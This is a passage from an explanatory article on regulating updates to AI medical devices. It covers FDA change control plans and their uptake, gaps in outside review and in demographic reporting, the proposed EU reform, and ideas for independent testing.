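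Change plans relieve only part of this problem, because the company has to predict the change. Freyer and colleagues argue that makers of innovative AI often can't, and that plans do not suit systems that learn without a fixed end point or agents that consult databases that others keep updating. One of the authors works for Philips, which makes medical devices and would benefit from easier updates. The European Commission proposed adding change plans to medical device law in December 2025, and lawmakers were still negotiating when Freyer and colleagues wrote.

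Few companies have used the US system so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or about 17 per cent. The agency published its final guidance only that December, so the share may have risen since.

A drawback of this flexibility is that fewer people outside the company look at each change. The FDA reviews the test method in advance, but the company runs the test, judges the result and keeps the records. Even when the company later submits another application, the FDA does not intend to re-examine whether earlier changes under the plan were adequate. A badly chosen group of test patients could therefore affect every later update.

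Only 26 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had public summaries that reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the data. A hospital that serves a mostly Black neighbourhood therefore often could not tell from the summary whether the original device had been tested on patients like its own, let alone whether a later update had.

The proposed EU reform would also loosen the rules for software that hospitals develop themselves. Hospitals could share it with each other more easily, and could keep using it for ten years after a commercial equivalent appeared. Freyer and colleagues worry that a company might supply its software through a hospital to avoid an assessment of its own.

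A regulator could keep most of the flexibility of change plans and still have the tests checked independently. It could require testing on new patients every few updates, publish the permitted loss of accuracy and have an outside laboratory repeat some of the comparisons. For a product like Apple's, which does one job, these steps would answer most of the objections to change plans. They would help less with a taskable robot, because a plan lists only changes the maker expects to make to the product. When a ward starts sending medicines with a robot that used to carry linen, the maker has not changed the product, so there may be no update to test.
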